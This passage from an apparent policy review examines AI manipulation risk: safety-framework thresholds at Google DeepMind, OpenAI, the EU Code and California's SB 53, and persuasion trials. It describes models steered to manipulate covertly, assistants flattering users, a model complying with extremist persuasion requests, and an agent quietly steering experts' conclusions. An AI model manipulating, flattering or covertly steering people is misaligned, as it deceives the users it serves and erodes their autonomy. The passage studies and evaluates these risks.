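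Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts the harm. Jedlička argues that, in practice, people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Jedlička still thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

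The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. The more important omission is that neither paper says how strong resistance would have to be to succeed.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may now have only years, and that the damage may also reduce their ability to adapt. British public bodies are an early test. One MP's caseworker described AI letters as occasional in 2024, and by late 2026 several bodies had changed their rules, which is faster than the reply suggests. But many of the changes limit what people can send, which is part of the harm the flooding model predicts.

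Kasirzadeh answers the charge of excessive complexity by saying that a complex model shows people what to monitor. That helps only if someone also says which results would count against the model. The better reply is to state each link as a claim that researchers can check:

| Link | Checkable claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | As more residents use chatbots, each case takes more staff time | The office's own tools save as much time as the letters cost |
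| Uniform debate | 100 letters written with AI contain fewer distinct arguments than 100 written without it | They contain as many, or more |
| Overreliance | After a year with the software, staff do worse without it than they did before | They do just as well |
| Correlated finance | Funds that use the same model sell at the same time more often than similar funds that don't | They sell together no more often |
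| Polycrisis | An agency dealing with one AI harm responds more slowly to another | It responds as fast, or faster because it has practised |
| Disempowerment | Governments respond less to voters as they come to rely less on taxing wages | Their responsiveness doesn't change |

This reply works well for the separate links but less well for the whole chain. Each claim could be true and the catastrophe still very unlikely, because the effects might be small or people might interrupt them. Disproving one link may not refute the model either, since a supporter can always propose another route. Supporters could prevent this by saying in advance which links their model requires.

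*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks gradual delegation to AI into steps and says that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that the existential danger arises only when people permanently lose the means to change the arrangement. Permanence is the hardest part to test because nobody can observe a permanent loss in advance, but institutions can find out how hard it is to go back. A hospital can switch off its bed-management software for a day, and a ministry can try to change its AI supplier. The case for irreversible decline becomes weaker if most ministries that try this succeed within a few months, and stronger if they give up because nobody remembers how the work was done before.

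## How do companies and regulators set thresholds for these harms?

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must act, usually by adding safeguards before it releases a model. Large AI companies set thresholds in published safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice and a California law, SB 53, now require such frameworks from the developers they cover. All these documents deal with biological and cyber attacks, but they differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, OpenAI had one and removed it, the EU Code requires one, and SB 53 does not include it.

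### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind bases its framework on "critical capability levels". Its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then set each level at the minimum capability needed to cause it. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents this level as a way to apply the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) says the new category covers models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs, but the actual threshold in the framework is much higher.

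Version 3.1, which the company published in April 2026 as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines the level in one long sentence. Five phrases in it do most of the work:

- "manipulative capabilities": The level concerns what a model can do, not how often it does it. A model that never manipulates anyone in ordinary use could still reach it.
- "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior": Both must change, so it isn't enough to talk people into an opinion they never act on. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially".
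- "identified high stakes contexts": The company picks the contexts. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, it chose domains in which its own experts thought severe harm least remote.
- "over the course of interactions with the model": People must be dealing with the model itself. The French network that used Claude to write thousands of articles for invented news sites would probably fall outside, because its readers never talked to Claude.
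- "additional expected harm at severe scale": "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe".

The word "expected" matters most for diffuse harms. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage has an expected harm of $500 million. So does a model that is certain to cost 25 million users $20 each. The wording can therefore cover harm that doesn't come from a single event, provided that someone adds up the small losses.

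The levels for weapons and cyberattacks end with almost the same words about severe harm but begin differently. The weapons level, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, is about a model that helps people with low to medium resources in set "reference scenarios". The cyber level is about help with high-impact attacks. Both involve help with something that everyone would recognise as an attack. The manipulation level describes only a change in people who talk to the model, without specifying an actor or an act. It also requires that the change "reasonably" result in the harm, so assessors must judge a causal link that is more or less assumed in the other two levels.

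Google DeepMind labels its manipulation level "exploratory", calls the research "nascent" and warns that the level may change substantially.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for weapons but none for manipulation or cyber. A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they prompt a response before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer also complained that the company doesn't explain where "significant" ends and "severe" begins.

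A lower level would be especially useful for manipulation. Most of the influence operations that developers have caught had small audiences, and a model could make such operations somewhat more effective for years without causing anything close to severe harm. Google has other policies for less severe risks, but they don't commit it to the framework's sequence of assessment, safeguards and review. The company says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

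### Which routes the level covers

Google DeepMind puts the manipulation level in the misuse section of its framework and defines misuse as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. That definition fits outsiders who run a covert campaign, but it fits the other three routes to large-scale manipulation less well.

If a company steers its own assistant, the threat actor is the company. The framework covers misuse by insiders, but treats background checks and access restrictions as enough for now. Those controls might stop a rogue engineer, but not a chief executive who decides the assistant should oppose a competition law. If a product learns to flatter its users, nobody is misusing it. If a model manipulates people for its own ends, Google DeepMind would assess it under misalignment, where one tracked level covers whether a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation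 to undermine human control.

The framework also recommends how well a company should protect a model's weights from theft once the model reaches a given level. All three misuse levels get the same recommendation, for different reasons. For manipulation, Google DeepMind argues that the harm would come more slowly and that society can defend itself, so it would be wrong to slow innovation with stricter security. That is reasonable if society's defences hold, but slow harms can weaken them too, and nobody can recall a stolen model if the defences fail years later.

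### How Gemini models have scored

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had reached neither the manipulation level nor the earlier alert threshold, which warns staff that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Google DeepMind (2026) says it based these tests on the experiments it published in March 2026.

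The level is defined relative to a world without generative AI, and Gemini 3 Pro did add something against that baseline, but not enough to reach the level. Comparing a model with earlier ones can reveal a sudden jump but could miss a steady climb. Suppose each of five successive models persuades two percentage points more people than the one before, and the test can detect only differences of four points or more. None of the five would show a significant gain over its predecessor, yet the last would persuade ten points more people than the model that preceded the first. An alert threshold guards against this if it stays fixed.

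Google DeepMind sometimes changes how it applies its thresholds. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had triggered the alert for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better on one set of biology tests but didn't trigger the alert, because the company had adopted a new version of the framework that it describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The new calibration may well be more accurate, but anyone comparing ratings over time has to check whether a difference comes from the model or the threshold. This will be harder with an exploratory level that the company expects to rewrite.

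Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results are easier to follow than its manipulation results because the summary includes figures for cyber, which show readers what progress would look like, but none for manipulation. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, which was enough to reach the alert threshold for cyber but not the capability level.

The company now seems to be putting more work into manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about 12 on weapons and seven on cyber, and includes testing by outside groups. However, the report's chapter on misuse safeguards has headings only for cyber and weapons.

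A model below the manipulation threshold may still attempt harmful persuasion for anyone who asks. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even on subjects such as radicalisation, without testers having to trick it. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests. Of the three companies, only Google has a dedicated manipulation level, yet its model complied the most. These attempts may not persuade anyone, but a capability threshold gives a developer no reason to worry about compliance until the model is already very persuasive.

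### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a test version from December 2023, rated models on persuasion as well as on cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. A "medium" model could write content about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. A "high" model could write content roughly as persuasive as an advertisement from a reputable political campaign, and a "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024.

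These levels were useful because testers could compare a model's writing with human writing. But "high" described persuasive content that society already lives with. Campaigns buy persuasive advertisements at every election, and few people would call one a catastrophe. A model might be much more worrying because it can hold a million separate conversations, but the levels measured only how persuasive the content was, not how many people it reached.

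In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion out. Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which ones they failed. Here is how large-scale manipulation might fare:

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | Does large-scale manipulation meet it? |
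|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to severe harm | Probably; a forged crisis could start a riot or worse |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful; testers can measure changed minds, but not the damage to a country |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme cases |
| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost | Probably, since chatbots make long personal conversations very cheap |
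| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't put right | Perhaps for an election result; unclear for a slow loss of trust |

Severity seems to be the main obstacle, and OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm when explaining the removal. The definition covers deaths and financial losses. A covert campaign that changed the result of a referendum would not count as harm under it unless analysts could show that the result led to deaths or enormous losses, which they would dispute for decades.

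OpenAI's second reason was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people find out where content came from.

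Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that it was a mistake to downgrade deception when language models were becoming more persuasive. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "high" threshold can't be released until an internal safety group has reviewed the safeguards and the company's leaders have approved the release. No result on a persuasion test would now delay a release under the framework, and investigators can ban an influence operation only once it is using the product.

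OpenAI's choices are also hard to reconcile. It tracks AI self-improvement, which doesn't kill anyone directly either. The worry is that AI progress speeds up so much that other dangers become unmanageable, and OpenAI itself describes the consequences as hard to predict. One could argue that a public that can no longer agree on what is true would also make other dangers unmanageable, with consequences that are also hard to predict.

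The 2025 framework also created "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but deserve more threat modelling. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats there. It could have moved persuasion there too, which would have committed it to developing the threat model further and working on better tests. Removing persuasion altogether seems the weakest part of the decision, because the research categories are meant for capabilities that are poorly measured.

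Some evidence supports the company's reply. Its investigators exposed the Russian and Iranian operations described earlier without using a persuasion threshold. A threshold would not have caught these operations, because they relied more on invented experts and forged recordings than on unusual persuasive skill. OpenAI also argues that the bar should be high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

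Regulation has since brought persuasion back into OpenAI's obligations. The *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published separate frameworks to meet their duties under SB 53 and the EU rules, and that the EU Code requires its signatories to address manipulation.

### What the EU Code requires

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

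This is wider than Google DeepMind's level in one respect, because the harm doesn't have to involve deaths or a sum of money. The difference comes from the AI Act, which counts serious effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole" as systemic risks if they arise from the most capable models and can spread at scale. But the word "strategic" suggests that someone has a plan, so an assistant that flatters its users because training rewarded flattery may not be covered.

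For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios that show how it could come about, in enough detail to guide the rest of the assessment. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what they don't know.

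A developer could base a tier on the earlier referendum scenario, such as "persuades undecided voters to switch sides twice as often as a trained canvasser does". The Code allows other criteria in place of tiers for some risks, but not for the four it names. So a company has to set a measurable tier for persuasion even if it regards persuasion as too hard to measure.

The developer still chooses where to set the tier, and it could set it so high that no model will reach it for years. Regulators can challenge that choice, but they would need their own view of how persuasive is too persuasive, which the Code does not specify.

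The Code's treatment of other diffuse harms was controversial. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected that a draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They thought a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament had passed. The final version, from July 2025, tells signatories to consider such risks when identifying those their model poses, but lets them decide which are systemic, whereas the four named risks always count as systemic. EPD's complaint that the manipulation entry is too abstract still applies, because the entry mentions neither elections nor any particular tactic.

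A signatory could therefore assess manipulation thoroughly without ever considering the planning office flooded with long letters. It would have to give reasons for concluding that its model poses no systemic risk to public administration, but that conclusion would be easy to defend because people can write such letters with any chatbot on the market.

### California, Anthropic and Shanghai

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars.

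The law nonetheless excludes diffuse harms almost completely, because the damage must come from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Changing the result of an election isn't on the list. If an AI agent stole $1.2 billion from one bank by false pretences, that could qualify. If it stole $12 each from 100 million people over three years, the total would be the same, but a lawyer would struggle to call it a single incident.

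Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability wasn't yet understood well enough to include. It has since promised to publish regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. A reviewer could use such a report to ask about manipulation even without a threshold, which might suit a poorly understood risk better than a numerical threshold that lacks credibility.

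In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework that covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation alongside cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It has two kinds of threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release more tightly, and red lines mark risks that should lead the developer to suspend work.

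The Shanghai laboratory tested recent models and placed most of them past the yellow line for persuasion and none past the yellow line for cyber. Google DeepMind's ratings for Gemini 3 Pro a few months later were the reverse, with an alert for cyber and none for manipulation. Both results could be right, because the tests and models differed. The laboratory put models in the yellow zone if they influenced people effectively, whereas Google DeepMind required signs that the influence could lead to severe harm. A model can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. Readers who see that a model is "below the threshold for manipulation" therefore learn little unless they know which standard was used.

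### Do diffuse harms belong in these frameworks?

Three of the cases discussed so far would fare quite differently under the four main documents:

| Case | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's 2025 framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots posing as residents change a referendum result | Covered, if the company judges the harm severe | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A popular assistant flatters users into worse decisions | Doubtful, since nobody misuses it | Not covered | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Not covered |
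| AI-written letters overwhelm a planning office | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Not covered |

People who want frameworks to cover more of these harms can point out that companies use frameworks to decide whether to release a model. A risk outside the framework may have a policy, a team and a budget, but it is less likely to delay a launch that the rest of the company wants. Adding a risk to the framework also leads companies to develop tests for it. Google DeepMind knew little about how to measure manipulation when it added a level for it, and has since published a method and assessed its models against that level. These harms may also be severe enough to include, since the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and manipulation, among the most severe risks.

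One good argument against setting thresholds for diffuse harms is that developers would struggle to act on them. A developer that finds its model can help build a weapon can train it to refuse a fairly narrow set of requests, but persuasion depends on the same fluent conversation that customers pay for. A company that took a strict persuasion threshold seriously might have to withhold every capable model, and one that didn't would be tempted to set the threshold too high to have any effect. A threshold like that could do harm by making the public think the problem is under control.

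Another objection is political, because someone has to decide which contexts are high-stakes and which changes of belief are harmful. At Google DeepMind, that is mostly the company's own staff. The GovAI review criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a weakness for any risk, but it is worse when the harm itself is politically disputed.

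Assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose, causes another difficulty, which affects diffuse harms more than attacks. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk. If five companies each supplied a fifth of a country's chatbots, and together the chatbots were making people's opinions more alike, each company could truthfully say that if it withdrew, its users would switch to a rival and the harm would be the same. All five would pass, and no framework that assesses one model at a time would measure their combined harm.

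That problem supports OpenAI's claim that some solutions have to come from society, but only for some harms. It seems right to keep manipulation through conversation in the frameworks, and also to give it a lower tracked level, because a developer can test for it before release and act on the result. But a developer could not learn anything about the queue at the planning office by testing its next model. For harms like that, a commitment to publish how people use a model and to let outside researchers study the effects would do more good than a threshold.

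The case for a manipulation threshold depends on the tests behind it. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns severe real-world harm, but its evidence comes largely from volunteers who talk to a model in studies. If the volunteers' answers don't reliably predict what voters, investors or patients would do, the company could cross its threshold without knowing it, or delay a harmless model.

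## What do experiments show about AI's power to persuade?

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from trials in which volunteers have one conversation with a model. In these trials, models have changed people's political views, got them to sign petitions and give money, and beaten expert human persuaders in text chats. For changing beliefs, the amount of information a model supplies seems to matter more than manipulative techniques, which explain less of these results than one might expect.

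### How a single-conversation trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can increase support for a tram line. They ask 2,000 people to rate their support from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign half to talk to a chatbot that argues for the tram, and the other half, the control group, to talk to a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again. If average support rises from 50 to 60 in the tram group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is nine points. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so anything else that changes people's answers should affect both.

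The measured effect depends on what the control group does. If the control group chats with the AI about cooking, the trial measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation, but if it reads a leaflet arguing for the same position, the trial measures only what the chatbot adds beyond the leaflet. Many trials also ask people to do something, such as sign a petition or give up part of their fee, because moving a slider to report an opinion requires no commitment.

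### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They split participants at random into three groups of similar size. One group talked to a "steered" model, which had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another talked to an "unsteered" model, which also had a covert goal but had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that favoured one side. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges and covered three subjects:

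- Public policy: participants rated a policy, then could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a civic group.
- Finance: they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask for a professional adviser and invest a small bonus.
- Health: they chose between a stronger food supplement with more side effects and a gentler one, then could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

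The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and they debriefed everyone at the end. They counted a belief as "flipped" if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side, and as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

They reported the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the steered model and 328 didn't. In the card group, 99 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore:

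(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 0.963 ÷ 0.2025 ≈ 4.76

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. A ratio of 4.76 sounds as if the model made people almost five times as likely to strengthen their belief, but the shares were 49% and 17%, so they were about three times as likely. The raw counts for all three subjects also show how much the ratio depends on the cards:

| Subject | Strengthened belief: cards | Unsteered model | Steered model | Odds ratio, steered model against cards |
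|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |

Finance has by far the highest odds ratio, although a smaller share of people strengthened their belief there than in the other two subjects. The ratio is high because the finance cards persuaded so few people. But in finance the steered model changed the minds of over 65% of those who started on the other side, compared with 55% in health and about 49% in public policy.

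The effects on actions were smaller. About 40% of people signed the policy petition after talking to the steered model, 39% after the unsteered one and 34% after reading the cards. In finance, the shares who invested their bonus were 62%, 60% and 52%, in the same order. Neither model clearly increased either of the health actions or donations to the civic groups.

Results also varied by country, which a developer testing only in the UK would have missed. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

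### Why the health results differed

In health, the unsteered model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious about health, so it kept to the information in its instructions and repeated itself. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the unsteered model's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in public policy, and found it much more repetitive in health.

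The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results. People may trust other users more than analysts. The studies can't separate the two explanations, because the subject, the style of the cards and the model's behaviour all changed together. Researchers could easily test the second one by rewriting the health cards in the style of the finance cards. Until someone does, the health results are weak evidence that safety training protects people.

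### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, how much it changes what people believe or do. In the public policy conversations, the steered model used at least one of the eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the unsteered model. The two models did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes, though the steered model should have been much more persuasive if the cues caused most of the persuasion.

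This could be because both models also gave people plenty of ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the effect on their beliefs. Even the steered model used none of the listed cues in about 70% of its responses. It did have some advantage in the other subjects, strengthening more beliefs in finance and flipping more in health. But the researchers counted cues only in public policy, so these results don't show whether the cues caused that advantage.

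People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned others or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. This correlation doesn't show that guilt appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when people were already resisting. To test whether they backfire, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations include a guilt appeal.

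An experiment on financial and emotional decisions also suggests that psychological techniques add little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), some participants talked to an agent that had only a hidden goal, and others to one that also used established psychological techniques. The first agent was nearly as effective as the second. Participants were more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, perhaps because they took the agent's advice about numbers to be objective.

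So a low rate of manipulative cues doesn't show that a model is bad at persuading people. Developers still have reason to count the cues, because manipulation is a process harm even when it fails. But they need to test separately how conversations with the model affect people.

### What makes a model persuasive

AISI has run the largest trials. In one, which *Science* published in December 2025, AISI and its academic partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The models that packed their replies with factual claims were the most persuasive, and researchers could increase the effect through extra training and better instructions. Neither a model's size nor personalisation made the biggest difference. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader can't check 20 claims in ten minutes,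 and the eight cues don't cover invented facts, so a test of manipulation should also include fact-checking.

Early models were about as persuasive as humans on average, according to a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), though results differed widely between studies. Newer models are more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of human persuaders on ten British policy questions, using a control group that chatted about something unrelated to politics.

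| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had a fair chance against the AI. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

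The AI's main advantage was probably how much it wrote and how fast. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more. However, coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims than before, and their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly. That was only one or two extra claims per conversation, which may have been too few to matter.

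These experiments all took place in writing, which suits a language model, while a canvasser who is good in person may be less persuasive in text. But campaigns already send voters billions of text messages, and in text chats the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

### From changed minds to signatures

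*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beliefs predict actions, with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes. They counted as having signed only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

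In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. They also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more. In the second, which used different strategies, the effect on signing was 19.7 points. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, draws on this trial. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 21% of people signed without the persuasive conversation and 40% signed with it.

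Google DeepMind's steered model also got about 40% of people to sign, but its effect was only about seven percentage points because a third of the card group signed too. The two trials used different petitions and procedures, so the matching 40% is probably a coincidence. But comparing only the headline effects could easily make one model look nearly three times as persuasive as the other.

More surprisingly, the conditions that changed beliefs most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies was best at getting signatures (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan how they would act (21.2) and getting them to agree to small steps first (20.6).

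Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effects on support and on signing, and warn that studies of attitudes alone may mislead people about behaviour. The warning seems right, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for it, because they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

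Further analysis suggests why the two effects differ. The models changed beliefs mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to change who turns out to vote without changing many opinions, and an opinion survey could miss that completely. However, the result may not extend to voting, because signing a petition takes a few minutes and these participants were already being paid to chat at a screen.

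### When experts take an agent's advice

An AI model may have more influence on a society by advising a few analysts than by arguing with thousands of voters. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people often assume experts who use an AI agent still make the important decisions. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with the coding agent Claude Code (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The specialists had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in an imaginary cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

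Along the way, the participants made four technical decisions, each with two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

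The experts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When the researchers later asked for reasons, 77% of the experts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

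The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's direct advice to expand or end the programme shifted it by an estimated 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four technical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an adviser can steer a conclusion through earlier choices that look purely technical. Herdağdelen and colleagues call the prediction analysis exploratory, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, so the study needs repeating with a larger group.

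Following the agent may also have been sensible, because both answers were reasonable and an expert with a deadline lost little by accepting the one it offered. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI, compared with 6% with it. The danger is greater outside the trial, where there is no random assignment and one model may push thousands of analysts toward the same answer.

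### Tests without volunteers

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Some, such as Kowal and colleagues' benchmark on extremist topics, test whether a model will write harmful persuasive text when asked. DarkBench, which Akbulut and colleagues review, tests for habits such as flattering users and trying to keep them talking, so it is relevant to products that learn to please their users.

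Other studies test whether models can recognise manipulation. In *DarkPatterns-LLM*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now old, to spot harmful replies in 401 examples. The models recognised 84% of the replies that risked physical harm but only 71% of those that undermined the user's autonomy. The main score is misleadingly named the "Manipulation Resistance Index", though it measures detection. A model that is good at spotting manipulation might also be good at manipulating.

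A benchmark can't show whether an AI's reply would change anyone's mind. An AISI researcher argues in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that a reply's effect depends on who the user is, what they already thought and the context in which they read it, and that only randomised trials can measure that effect well.

Akbulut and colleagues had a second model play participants with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. This let them collect far more conversations than they could have with people, and make the tested model more aggressive, since no real person would read its replies. The steered model used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its responses to simulated users and the unsteered one in 22.3%, both more than double the rates with real people. A model that was only helping the simulated user decide used them in 1.9%. The simulation ranked the conditions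 correctly but overstated the rates, so it would be a poor basis for a numerical threshold.

People can't read every response, so Akbulut and colleagues used another model as a judge to find the cues. The judge was right on 95% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. The researchers then tested it on borderline replies, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. Its accuracy fell to 57%. When it reported a cue, the labellers agreed with it about 70% of the time.

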